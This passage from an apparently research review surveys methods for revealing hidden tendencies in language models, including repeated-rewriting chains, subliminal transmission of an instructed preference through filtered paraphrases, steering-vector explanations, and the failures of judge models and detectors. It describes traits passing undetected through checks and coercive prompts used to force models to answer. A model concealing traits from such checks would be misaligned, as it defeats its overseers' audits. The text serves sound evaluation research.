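The companies use similar training methods, which could explain the agreement. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the cause is learning from human preferences. A model trained to please very many people, without learning what each of them wants, may drift towards writing that most people find convincing. That could explain why the essays became both more emotional and more analytical. But the study didn't compare models before and after this training, so this is still a guess.

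The models may also have learned a shared idea of what edited English looks like. Published prose has fewer contractions and personal asides than a student's draft, and a human copy-editor might change the essays in similar ways. The students are an imperfect comparison because they were revising their own work and had no reason to remove their voice. Giving professional editors the same drafts and prompts would provide a better comparison.

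Models trained on similar text can learn the same associations without any preference training. BART and PEGASUS come from different companies and learned to summarise from example summaries, yet both were most likely to invent a nationality for people with Asian names. This is good evidence that the association is common in written English, but we can learn little from it about what is peculiar to either model.

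Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, show that different training can change how a model edits. They observed that people tend to make self-contained edits that keep the meaning, while models scatter changes through a text and often alter what it says. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to suggest edits to rude or confused arguments, using this reward:

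reward = α × appropriateness of the edited argument + (1 − α) × share of edits that are human-like

The weight α sets the balance between the two aims. An edit counts as human-like only if it keeps the sentence's meaning close to the original, doesn't make the sentence less fluent, and adds and deletes text in a pattern typical of human editors. The software that judged this was trained largely on about 173,000 human edits to Wikipedia, Wikinews and scientific papers.

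The trained model's edits were substantially more human-like than those of the competing methods. When it edited an argument several times, the result was nearly as appropriate as a full rewrite. If a change of reward can replace the usual habit of heavy rewriting, that habit can't be a fixed feature of language models, though these findings don't show where it comes from.

Differences between models are more informative about an individual model. Given the same records, Gemma played down women's illnesses and Llama 3 did not. GPT-5-mini, Gemini and Claude moved the students' essays in a similar direction but by different amounts, so the amount may be more informative about each model than the direction.

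## Making faint traces visible: repeated rewriting and training on paraphrases

A tendency can be too weak to show up in a single output. Suppose a model adds "breathtaking" to one in every hundred descriptions of a sea view that it rewrites. Someone who reads fifty separate rewrites will usually find the word once or not at all. But if the model rewrites each of fifty descriptions fifty times, always starting from its previous version, about 20 of the final texts will contain the word, provided that the model never removes it.

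In a serial reproduction chain, each output becomes the source for the next transformation. Researchers can also train a copy of the model on many of its rewrites and check how the copy has changed.

### Bartlett's method and the convergence result

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced serial reproduction in 1932. It works like the children's game of Telephone, in which each player passes on what they think they heard. The final message often differs drastically from the original, and the changes are systematic because people fill in what they missed with what they expect.

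In *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction*, Meylan, Nair and Griffiths (2021) give the example of a listener who hears something like "I bought a bear at the farmers' market". The sound fits "bear" slightly better than "pear", but "pear" is nine times as probable in that sentence, so the listener will probably say "pear" when repeating it.

Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 where such a chain ends up. Their result, as Zhu and Griffiths set it out, depends on these assumptions:

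- All learners have the same prior over the possible hypotheses, and agree on how probable each hypothesis makes the data.
- Each learner samples a hypothesis in proportion to its probability given the data, instead of always choosing the most probable one.
- Each learner then generates data for the next learner at random from that hypothesis.
- The chain runs for long enough.

Under these conditions, the distribution of learners' hypotheses converges to the prior, and the first learner's data stop mattering, as long as the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other. The proof works because each learner draws a hypothesis given the data and then draws new data given that hypothesis. This is Gibbs sampling, which statisticians use to draw from distributions they can't sample directly.

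### A chain with two states

The earlier example of the analyst, with a 70% masculine prior, illustrates this. Suppose each text contains a cue to the analyst's gender that is right 80% of the time, which gives the same likelihood ratio of 4 as before. A reader then has a 36.8% chance of concluding that the analyst is a man after a feminine cue, and a 90.3% chance after a masculine one.

If the previous reader settled on a woman, the next one settles on a man with a probability of

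0.2 × 0.903 + 0.8 × 0.368 = 0.475

If the previous reader settled on a man, the figure is 0.8 × 0.903 + 0.2 × 0.368 = 0.796. Repeating the calculation gives the first two columns of percentages below. The last column uses a cue that is right 99% of the time, as in a much more faithful rewriting task.

| Rewrites | Man, if the chain began with a man (80% cue) | Man, if it began with a woman (80% cue) | Man, if it began with a woman (99% cue) |
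|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 48% | 3% |
| 2 | 73% | 63% | 6% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% | 15% |
| 10 | 70% | 70% | 27% |
| 50 | 70% | 70% | 64% |
| 100 | 70% | 70% | 69% |

Every column approaches the prior of 70%. With the 99% cue, a single rewrite turns a woman into a man in only 3% of texts, which a small study could easily miss, but the prior is easy to see after a hundred rewrites. In this idealised case, the end point depends only on the prior, and the speed depends on how strongly the source constrains the output.

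### Chains on BERT and GPT-4

*Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) applied the idea to BERT, an older Google model trained to fill in missing words. At each step, the software blanked out a random word in a sentence and drew a replacement from BERT's probabilities. After many rounds, little of the starting sentence should remain.

BERT was a good test case because its training text, Wikipedia and a collection of books, was available for comparison. Yamakoshi and colleagues collected 5,000 sentences from the chains and ranked the words by frequency. This ranking correlated at 0.75 with the ranking in the training text, compared with 0.48 for a rival sampling method. But the sentences had slightly too many nouns and too few verbs, and some were odd, such as "She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters".

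The chains also tended to get stuck. Once a sentence contained "Papua New Guinea", for instance, BERT was unlikely to change any one of the three words while the other two remained. Some chains repeated the same sentence for 5,000 rounds. Yamakoshi and colleagues solved this by giving each round a 1 in 1,000 chance of blanking out the whole sentence and starting again.

Zhu and Griffiths used chains to estimate GPT-4's priors, including the one about proteins and genes. They ran 100 chains of twelve steps at temperature 1, with GPT-4 doing only half of each step. To study lifespans, for example, they told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. Ordinary software then picked the next question's age at random between 1 and GPT-4's answer. The researchers therefore knew exactly how each answer produced the next question, which nobody knows when a model rewrites a text. The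 protein chains showed no detectable change after seven or eight steps.

One of their results shows how hard it can be to interpret an end point. GPT-4 saw the outcome of ten coin flips and predicted how the same coin would land in another 100. Its prediction then set the chance of heads for the next round of ten flips. The final predictions clustered near 0% and 100% heads, and Zhu and Griffiths interpret this as GPT-4's prior, which resembles the one found in people.

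But a model that just repeated the share of heads it had seen would drift to the same extremes. Once ten flips all came up heads, it would predict 100% heads, and every later flip in that chain would be heads. The drift may therefore come from copying rather than from an expectation that coins are heavily biased.

### Telephone games with longer texts

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains on ordinary prose. They gave six models, including GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3, twenty scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments written by people. The models had to rephrase each text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. Each chain had 50 steps, and software scored the texts for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

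One comment began "You are certainly no friend of mine" and called its target an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, the writer was ending a friendship with someone who showed "a lack of empathy, arrogance, and insincerity". The rephrasing had softened the insult and added a complaint about empathy and a friendship that the original denies. When GPT-3.5 took inspiration from the comment instead, the chain ended in advice on forming genuine connections. When it continued the comment, the chain ended in a tribute to a dead friend whose "laughter and light" would live on.

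To compare the tasks, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial one:

final score = I + s × initial score

The common end point, which they call an attractor, is the score that this formula leaves unchanged, I/(1 − s). Its strength is 1 − s when the slope s is between 0 and 1. If I is 0.3 and s is 0.5, the end point is 0.6 and the strength is 0.5. A text that starts at 0 moves to 0.3 after one chain and 0.45 after two.

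Perez and colleagues report that looser tasks pull texts towards a common end point more strongly than rephrasing does. Averaged over the models and the four scores, the strength of this pull was higher than for rephrasing by 0.22 to 0.42 for continuing a text and by 0.04 to 0.24 for taking inspiration from it (95% credible intervals).

These tasks differ in more than the freedom they allow, so Perez and colleagues ran a more direct test on Llama 3 8B. They always asked for a new text inspired by the source, but varied the permitted changes in five steps from "very minor" to "radical". The pull was again stronger when the model had more freedom, except for length, which is unsurprising because a request for minor changes doesn't clearly restrict length.

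The finding therefore seems sound, although the direct test covers only one small model. A slope near zero means that the initial score no longer predicts the final one, but that would also be true if the final texts were scattered at random. This ambiguity matters most for continuing a text, since a continuation doesn't have to share the tone of what came before. Toxicity scores did collapse to a narrow peak near zero, but for positivity, the Llama 3 chains ended in two separate peaks.

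From the two-state example, we would expect chains to approach their end point faster in looser tasks, where the source is a weaker cue, and to reach the same end point in every task. The chains differed from the second expectation, because taking inspiration from a text and continuing it both led to more positive texts than rephrasing it did. An end point is therefore evidence about a model doing a particular task, and it may not reveal a single prior behind all tasks.

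Rephrasing also left the spread of positivity largely unchanged, even after 50 steps. A strict instruction can leave very little drift for repeated rewriting to amplify.

In these chains, post-training may have reinforced an existing drift away from hostile language. Perez and colleagues compared Mixtral and Llama 3 70B with their untuned versions. The end point for toxicity was about equally low with and without tuning, but tuning seemed to strengthen the pull towards it. The researchers chose only five of the twenty texts for their range of toxicity, so the estimates rest on few hostile examples.

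Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) had earlier used the telephone game to study which content survives. According to Perez and colleagues, the study found that models have biases similar to people's, favouring gender stereotypes, threats, social information, and negative over positive information. This is compatible with a drift towards low toxicity, since a text can report a threat in polite language.

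### A hundred steps with Gemini

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) used a more recent model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, and longer chains, with 100 chains of 100 steps for each text at temperature 1. At each step the model had to pass on "the important parts" of what it had received, so the task was closer to summary than to paraphrase.

In one study, ten texts made the same claims about artificial sweeteners with different degrees of confidence, from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale of 0 to 10. After 100 rewriting steps, all of them were close to 4.4. A faint trace of the original differences remained, with the initially assertive texts ending at 4.54 on average and the hesitant ones at 4.29.

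Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the end point as the model's default level of certainty, but deleting words could produce much of the same effect. If a model drops "might" from a hesitant text and "irrefutable" from an assertive one, both become plain statements with a middling score. Another of their studies makes this more plausible. In that study, a news article shrank from 195 words to about 50, and only about 9 of its 26 tracked facts survived. Hedges were among the first things lost, and most of the loss happened within 20 steps.

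The instruction allowed the model to leave things out, so these losses are weak evidence about the model. The additions are more informative. One original text described three views on data privacy and contained no lists. The model made two changes that nobody had asked for. By the end of the chains, the texts had an average of 1.13 numbered or bulleted lists. They had also largely stopped attributing views to people and presented the issue as a framework with components.

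### Where the convergence result fails

The proof requires learners to sample, but much software picks the most probable output. In the two-state example with the 80% cue, a reader who always picks the likelier gender follows the cue, so the chain ends with men in 50% of texts and the 70% prior has no effect. With a 95% prior, the same reader chooses a man whatever the cue, and the chain ends with men in all texts. If the writer also always chooses the likeliest cue, a chain with the 70% prior keeps the gender it started with. A chain therefore doesn't remove the distortion that picking the most probable output causes in single texts.

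Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models from several companies paraphrase sentences for 15 rounds, generating ten candidates each time and keeping the most probable. The texts alternated between two versions instead of settling on one wording or continuing to vary. For example, the filibuster "serves as a safeguard to prevent" something in one round, "acts as a protection to stop" it in the next, and is a safeguard again in the round after that.

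Wang and colleagues measured this by comparing each paraphrase with the one two rounds earlier, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.60 for Llama 3 70B. The likely reason is that a paraphrase has to differ from its source, and returning to the version before the source always meets that requirement. A Bayesian learner doesn't have to avoid repeating what it received.

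The cycle persisted under a higher temperature, a random choice among four prompts, and a rotation of four different models. It weakened when the candidate was picked at random, as we would expect if picking the most probable one is part of the cause. Paraphrases by other models also became increasingly predictable to Llama 3 8B as the rounds went on. These end points may therefore reflect wordings that many models favour, in which case they would tell us little about any one model.

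Changing the instructions violates another assumption, because the learners no longer relate a text to its meaning in the same way. Small changes seem harmless, since Perez and colleagues got similar results with five wordings of each prompt. But a document that one model translates, another summarises and a third polishes has no single prior to converge to. When Perez and colleagues alternated Llama 3 8B with Mistral 7B, the end point was often, but not always, between those of the two models.

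Chains may also settle at different end points, as with the two peaks for positivity or the sentences in which BERT got stuck. Researchers can check for this by starting chains from very different texts. If the results still depend on the starting text, the chains haven't revealed a prior.

Repeated rewriting also tends to preserve insertions. Once a model has added "North Korea's" to a sentence, the name is part of the next source, and a faithful model should keep it. If the model adds the name in 1% of rewrites and deletes it in 0.1%, then in the long run 91% of the texts will contain it. That figure mostly reflects how rarely the model deletes anything, so it shouldn't be read as a 91% belief about whose missiles they are. A fair test would start some chains with no country, some with North Korea and some with Iran, and compare how often each name appears and disappears.

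Perez and colleagues avoid the word "prior" for reasons like these. They use "attractor" to describe what texts move toward as they are repeatedly rewritten, and don't assume that models have priors as people do.

### A preference hidden in faithful paraphrases

Repeated rewriting makes small changes to a text add up, but it may not reveal a tendency that affects a model's choice of words without changing what the text says. Training a copy of the model on paraphrases can reveal such a tendency.

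The idea comes from Cloud and colleagues (2025), who studied what they call subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After training on those numbers, a copy of the model named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before training, even though the numbers had nothing to do with owls.

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) replaced the numbers with paraphrases. They told the teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved a certain animal and thought about it all the time. The teacher then paraphrased 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects such as microscopes, with strict instructions to preserve the meaning.

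Another model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded those that scored 0.95 or lower. They also removed paraphrases containing words associated with the animal, such as "ocean", "swim" and "pod" for dolphins. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each.

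Training on any paraphrases might change a model's answers, so Gisler and colleagues trained another student on paraphrases written by a teacher with no instruction about animals. The original sentences and the filters were the same. The table shows how much more often a student named the animal when its teacher had been told to love that animal than when its teacher had no such instruction.

| Animal | Difference in percentage points | p-value |
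|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | below 0.001 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | below 0.001 |
| Owl | +3.6 | 0.131 |
| Elephant | +2.6 | 0.002 |
| Wolf | +2.1 | 0.026 |

The effect was large for two animals, small for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. (The owl's average is higher than the elephant's, but it varied more from question to question.)

In another test, the teacher paraphrased sentences that insulted its favourite animal, such as one calling dolphins vicious bullies. The student still came to prefer that animal, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. Frequent mentions of the animal can't explain this, because when a teacher without the instruction paraphrased the same insults, its student did not differ significantly from the untrained model. That student named dolphins in 34.4% of answers, compared with 31.8% for the untrained model, and eagles in 13.5%,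 compared with 14.0%.

### How faithful were the paraphrases?

The most obvious objection is that the teacher's affection for the animal showed in the paraphrases. Gisler and colleagues had a second model, GPT-5-mini, score a sample of the paraphrases again, and it rejected 1% to 2% of those the first judge had accepted. They then read the rejected ones among the animal-loving teachers' paraphrases of insults. Seven softened or reversed an insult to dolphins, which was 0.3% of those the first judge had accepted, and two did so for eagles.

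Some of these changes soften the original, which is the kind of addition this reference is looking for. "Brutal predators" became "fierce hunters", and dolphins "competing violently for mates" became dolphins "passionately vying" for them. But such changes are probably too rare to explain an 18-point change. They also can't explain the effect of the sentences about microscopes, which contain no insults.

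The wording did differ in less obvious ways. "Countless" appeared 24 times in the eagle-loving teacher's paraphrases and once in the other teacher's, though each sentence had about ten paraphrases, so one habitual rendering could account for many of the 24. No person scored the paraphrases for faithfulness, so subtle differences in meaning remain possible. Even so, someone looking for insertions would have found almost nothing in these texts, although the teacher was instructed to imbue its answers with its love for eagles.

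### The steering-vector account

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. A model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers. Adding a fixed list, called a steering vector, to these numbers can change the model's behaviour in a particular way. An instruction such as "You love cats" has much the same effect as adding a particular vector. The vector affects everything the model writes, including which of two equivalent wordings it prefers.

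A student that learns to imitate those small preferences ends up with a similar vector. That vector also affects what the student writes about animals, so the animal it names as its favourite changes too.

Blank and colleagues tested this mainly with number sequences. A teacher that kept its instruction but had the vector removed transmitted almost none of the preference through its outputs, while a model given the vector without the instruction did transmit it. When they undid the change along the vector's direction in a trained student, more than half of the preference disappeared. Using Llama 3.1 8B and a preference for tigers, they found that a single vector also carries the effect in paraphrases.

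The account might explain why some of Gisler and colleagues' animals had so little effect. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector directly never made the model name the animal, and the student models didn't learn a preference for those animals either. Owls, wolves and elephants may have similarly weak vectors in GPT-4.1 nano, but nobody has tested this.

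It also suggests why the effect usually requires the teacher and student to be the same model. The traces in the wording depend on how that model represents things, which differs from model to model. Gisler and colleagues tested only copies of one model.

The vector accounted for only part of the effect, and the effect was much weaker in Google's Gemma 3 4B than in Qwen. The training method also mattered. In all three models that Blank and colleagues compared, the preference was transmitted when training adjusted only a small set of added weights, but not when it adjusted all the weights.

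### What a search for insertions can miss

Gisler and colleagues' result weakens any argument that a model is neutral because its paraphrases are clean. Their teacher model was instructed to have a strong preference, yet it wrote thousands of paraphrases that passed strict checks. If a model adds nothing to a translation, that shows it can do the task faithfully, but not that it has no preferences about the subject.

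A student that doesn't change is also weak evidence that the teacher has no preference. The teacher received the same instruction about owls as about dolphins, but only the dolphin paraphrases had a clear effect on the student, so a researcher who relied on the student would have missed the teacher's preference for owls.

The method also requires a comparison teacher that lacks the preference. Gisler and colleagues could create one by leaving out an instruction, but a tendency acquired in training can't be removed that way. To test whether a model's faithful paraphrases contain traces of a political leaning, for example, a researcher would need a version trained in the same way without that leaning. Comparing models from before and after one stage of post-training might come close, though that stage would probably have changed many other things too.

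## Telling a disposition from an error

Training a model on paraphrases can reveal preferences even when no single text contains an insertion. When texts do contain insertions, a researcher has to find them among many correct outputs and then show that they are not just errors.

### Finding the added words

The most direct method is word alignment, in which software matches each word of a translation with the source words it translates. A word without a match may be an insertion. Other software scores the whole translation, either with a similarity score, which compares the embeddings of the source and the translation, or with a quality-estimation model, which is trained on human ratings to predict how good the translation is. Researchers can also ask a language model or a person to mark the errors.

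Vasileva and Sim tried several of these methods on the 197 Italian segments in which translators had noted 22 additions. Similarity scores were inadequate, presumably because one extra adjective barely changes the embedding of a sentence. Their quality-estimation model found 4 of the 22 additions and flagged nothing else. Word alignment found 17, including those 4, but it also flagged 59 of the 175 segments without a noted addition, so fewer than a quarter of its flags were right. (A few of the 59 are debatable. In one, "we're keeping our fingers crossed" became "we keep our fingers crossed and hope".)

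The same alignment software did far better with longer additions. On 44 segments from a system that revises translations automatically, it found 95% of the additions, and 95% of what it flagged was in fact an addition.

The software misses short additions because it flags a passage only if at least two consecutive words have no match. Lowering the threshold to one produced too many false flags, because correct translations often contain a single unmatched word. Vasileva and Sim describe the five missed additions as one word long, but "e luminoso" ("and bright") and "Per favore" ("please") have two. The software probably matched one of the two words with something in the English, such as "e" with an "and" later in the sentence. It could similarly miss "van Noord-Korea" by matching the phrase with "its".

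Vamvas and Sennrich (2022), in *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, looked for additions using a model that translates in the opposite direction. They compared how probable the source is given the whole translation with how probable it is when a phrase is deleted from the translation. If the deletion makes the source more probable, the phrase may be an addition. On real translations, human raters had marked an addition in only 4.0% of the flagged English–German segments and 1.7% of the Chinese–English ones. The equivalent method for omissions was right in 22.3% and 25.8% of cases. Differences in sentence structure between the languages caused some of the false flags, and real additions were also rare.

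### Rare insertions and false flags

Suppose that 50 of 10,000 translations contain an insertion, and a detector catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 40 translations that contain an insertion and about 100 that don't. Counting all 140 or so flags as insertions gives a rate of about 1.4%, when the true rate is 0.5%.

Word alignment would do much worse. At the error rates in Vasileva and Sim's test, it would raise about 3,400 flags on the same 10,000 translations, about 39 of them correct. Their test gave a better result mainly because 11% of its segments contained an addition.

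A standard correction from epidemiology, which Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines for judge models, estimates the true rate from the flagged rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of insertions that the detector flags, here 0.80, and specificity is the share of correct translations that it does not flag, here 0.99. The formula gives 0.00395/0.79, which is the expected 0.5%.

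When insertions are rare, a small error in the estimated false-flag rate can greatly change the corrected rate. If the detector wrongly flags 1.4% of correct translations instead of 1%, the corrected rate falls to about zero, and if it wrongly flags 0.6%, the corrected rate doubles to 1%. A researcher who tested the detector on 1,000 correct translations could easily see 6 or 14 false flags instead of the expected 10. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in content moderation. When one post in a thousand breaks the rules, a false-flag rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections wrong.

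It is therefore better to have people read all 140 flagged translations, which is a small job and removes most of the false flags. The missed insertions are harder to find, because the roughly 9,860 unflagged translations contain only 10 of them, and a sample of a few hundred will probably contain none.

Researchers can test a detector by planting additions and counting how many it finds, but planted additions may be easier to find than real ones. Vamvas and Sennrich trained a detector on artificial additions, and it did well on other artificial additions but found only 3% to 5% of the real ones.

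A low count is also uninformative if the detector misses most insertions. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about a judge model that recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in conversations with AI agents. If such a judge reports no defects, we can't put an upper limit on the true rate without human checks.

### Human annotators and judge models

Human annotators often disagree about additions. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared independent annotations of the same English–German and Chinese–English translations. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which is 1 if two annotators mark all the same errors and 0 if they have none in common. Human annotators' agreement with each other was 0.26 for additions, 0.36 for omissions and 0.37 for mistranslations. If two people marked the same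 number of additions, 0.26 would mean that about a quarter of each person's marks matched the other's.

Judge models agreed with the human annotators even less, with scores for additions between 0.11 and 0.21. All of these scores may understate agreement, because people can notice the same problem and label it differently. In Briakou and colleagues' data, annotators labelled refusals and comments variously as additions, omissions and non-translations.

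A more carefully designed judge can match an expert. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each report the errors in English–Russian translations, then had Claude merge the reports. The merged report included 60.3% of the errors that an expert had marked, and 45.8% of the errors it listed matched the expert's. For another human expert, the figures were 46.8% and 44.3%.

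At about $1,720 for 10,000 translations, compared with $48,920 for an expert, the merged judge would make large samples affordable. But these results cover all kinds of error, and experts agree so little that matching one is a modest standard.

A judge may also have the same bias that a researcher is using it to find. Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, gave 11 quality-estimation systems pairs of translations that differed only in the gender of a person whose gender the English source didn't specify. Most systems scored the masculine version higher. When the preceding sentence showed the person's gender, GPT-4o preferred the wrong version about 2.6 times as often for women as for men. A researcher who used these scores to look for unsupported masculine forms would miss many of them.

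Almaghout and colleagues found a similar failure with Arabic. About 60% of the translations that should have been in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. The human annotators scored these zero, as instructed. The judge models had the same instruction but gave them high scores, perhaps because they had seen much more Modern Standard Arabic in training.

In the same way, a judge that would itself attribute an unnamed missile programme to North Korea might accept "van Noord-Korea" as accurate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges tend to mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer.

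Using judges from several companies helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right about 92% of the time, but their errors overlapped so much that the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

Judges don't always favour their own output, though. Briakou and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label refusals and comments in translations, and it flagged the most in its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies of self-preference and found that judges' uncertainty about difficult cases accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect on average.

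A researcher can test a judge for a particular bias directly. For the missile sentence, the researcher could show the judge three Dutch translations that attribute the programme to one country each: North Korea, Iran and France. The English supports none of these attributions. If the judge flags France more often than North Korea, it shares the association and shouldn't be used to look for it.

### Why matched inputs matter

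The number of insertions depends partly on the source texts, because news reports mention unnamed governments more often than recipes do. A detector's count also includes false positives. Minimal pairs reduce both problems.

Suppose a model makes 50 insertions when translating 10,000 sentences about missile programmes, and 10 when translating 10,000 matched sentences about space programmes. A detector with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag about 140 translations in the first set and 108 in the second. Subtracting one count from the other nearly cancels the false flags, and dividing the difference of 32 by 0.79 gives about 40, the true difference. The ratio of the flag counts would still mislead, because the first set has only 1.3 times as many flags but five times as many insertions.

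This calculation assumes that the detector is equally accurate on both sets, and it can mislead if that is false. In Fiedler's comparison of two models' answers to biology questions, the judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. A correction that assumed equal accuracy ranked the worse model first with high confidence.

### Ruling out other explanations

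Even a real, repeated insertion may not reflect a disposition. Each of the main rival explanations predicts a different result when a researcher changes the conditions:

| Explanation | Control | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | Compare weaker and stronger models | Insertions become rarer as translations improve |
| Hidden system prompt or product filter | Test the bare model | Insertions disappear |
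| Ambiguous instructions | Vary the wording and forbid additions | Insertions disappear when forbidden |
| Inference from context | Remove or change the surrounding text | The added content changes too |
| Ordinary human practice | Give professional translators the same task | Translators make similar additions about as often |

The control for skill can mislead, because skilled translators also add things. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), professionals marked the errors in Chinese–English translations. Additions contributed 0.110 points to the average error score of the human translations, but 0.025 to that of machine systems from 2020.

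*Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) compared translations into 54 languages. Machines still translated more literally than people, but recent language models had narrowed the gap considerably. A better model might therefore add more than a weaker one because it translates more like a person. It helps to look at what a model adds as well as how often, because if the additions are random mistakes, the country named should vary.

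Testing the bare model is difficult when a company provides it only as a service. A researcher can leave out the system message, but can't see whether the company adds its own instructions or filters the output. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem.

An instruction meant to prevent an insertion should mention it specifically. *Prompting LLMs* (2025) tested the instruction "output translation only" by counting outputs that continued after a line break. That count would miss a country's name added inside the sentence. To find out whether a model adds names because the request is vague, one version of the prompt should forbid adding them.

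Existing collections of human additions show what translators consider normal. In Osmelak and colleagues' collection, "President Carter" becomes "American President Carter" and "105,000 pounds" becomes "105,000 British pounds". But Osmelak and colleagues selected sentences because they contained additions, so the collection can't show how often a translator would add a nationality. Measuring that frequency requires giving translators the same sentences, context and instructions as the model.

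Annotators could then compare the human and machine versions side by side, without knowing which is which. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) found that this layout drew attention to more serious errors of meaning in Chinese–English translations but made little difference to the mix of errors in English–German ones.

### A test for the North Korea sentence

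A researcher could investigate the Dutch translation as follows:

1. Find the original document, the prompt and the model. The only Dutch test data that Vasileva and Sim describe come from the system that revises translations automatically, so the name may have entered during a revision.
2. Write about 50 English sentences that refer to an unnamed country's missile programme as "its", and a matched version of each about a space programme.
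3. Have the bare model translate each sentence 20 times at temperature 1, with no context, after a sentence about North Korea, and after a sentence about Iran. Repeat all of this with an instruction to add no names.
4. Search the translations for countries, capitals and leaders. The English sentences name none, so a simple word list should find nearly every case. A Dutch speaker should read all the matches and a sample of the other translations.
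5. Give professional translators the same sentences, contexts and instructions.
6. Calculate the rate for each sentence before comparing conditions. Twenty translations of one sentence are not twenty independent pieces of evidence.
7. Repeat the test with weaker and stronger models. If the name keeps appearing, try other subjects, other languages and paraphrase.

If "Noord-Korea" appears only after the sentence about North Korea, the model is probably inferring the country from the context, as a translator might. If the name appears without any context, and much more often for missiles than for space programmes, that is good evidence of a learned association. The association would be especially strong if the name appeared even after the sentence about Iran.

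A model with a disposition to name owners might also name the company behind an unnamed merger or the club that owns an unnamed stadium, and would do so more often than human translators. If the model adds a country's name only once or twice in thousands of translations, and a different country each time, the original addition was probably an error.

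## Are transformations more revealing than open-ended prompts?

The full test of the North Korea sentence calls for about 12,000 translations, as well as help from professional translators. It would be much quicker to ask the model for a short news story about an unnamed country's missile programme, or to ask which country comes to mind. Transformations are worth the extra work only if they are better evidence, and "better" could mean several things:

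- Does the method get past answers that the model has learned to give?
- Is there a correct output to compare with?
- How weak a tendency can the method detect?
- How many kinds of trait can it show?
- Does the result survive a change of wording?
- Does it predict what the model does in other tasks?

Transformations avoid rehearsed answers fairly well and usually have a correct output to compare against, but they miss weak tendencies and give many traits no chance to appear. Neither transformations nor open-ended prompts have a good record of producing results that hold up when the prompt is reworded or that predict behaviour in other settings.

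### Getting past rehearsed answers

A rehearsed answer is one that post-training taught the model to give whenever a subject comes up. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) got many such answers when they gave ten models the Political Compass Test, which requires people to agree or disagree with 62 statements about politics and society, with no neutral option. When the prompt listed the options but didn't insist on a choice, three of the four GPT models never picked one, and the fourth did so once. In a sample of 100 unusable responses from all ten models, 95% stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion.

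Earlier researchers had mostly dealt with this by forcing the model to choose. Röttger and colleagues tried several prompts, the last of which said the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die unless the model picked an option. GPT-4 still hardly ever chose. The Llama 2 models chose when simply told to, but stopped complying when the prompt added threats. These models are long out of date, but if any model takes a side only under pressure, its choice is weak evidence of what it would say to an ordinary user.

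Indirect tests try to avoid the problem by not asking about the trait. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 looked almost unbiased on standard tests. For example, when a question about two social groups didn't contain enough information to answer, it correctly said so 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues then gave GPT-4 and seven other models lists of words and asked them to write one of two labels after each word.

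In one answer, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" after five of seven sciences. The bias score for this answer is

share of "girl" words that are humanities + share of "boy" words that are sciences − 1 = 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

An even split scores 0, and a split that follows the stereotype completely scores 1. The eight models showed stereotyped associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested and never refused the task.

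The test has its own weaknesses. It makes the model choose a label for every word, so a very slight association can produce the same answer as a strong one. Some of the labels are also ambiguous. GPT-4 put "white" after all eight pleasant words in one list and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, but English has long used these colours for good and bad without reference to people. When the researchers used typical African names instead of the word "black", the bias was smaller, so part of the original result probably comes from the colour words' other meanings.

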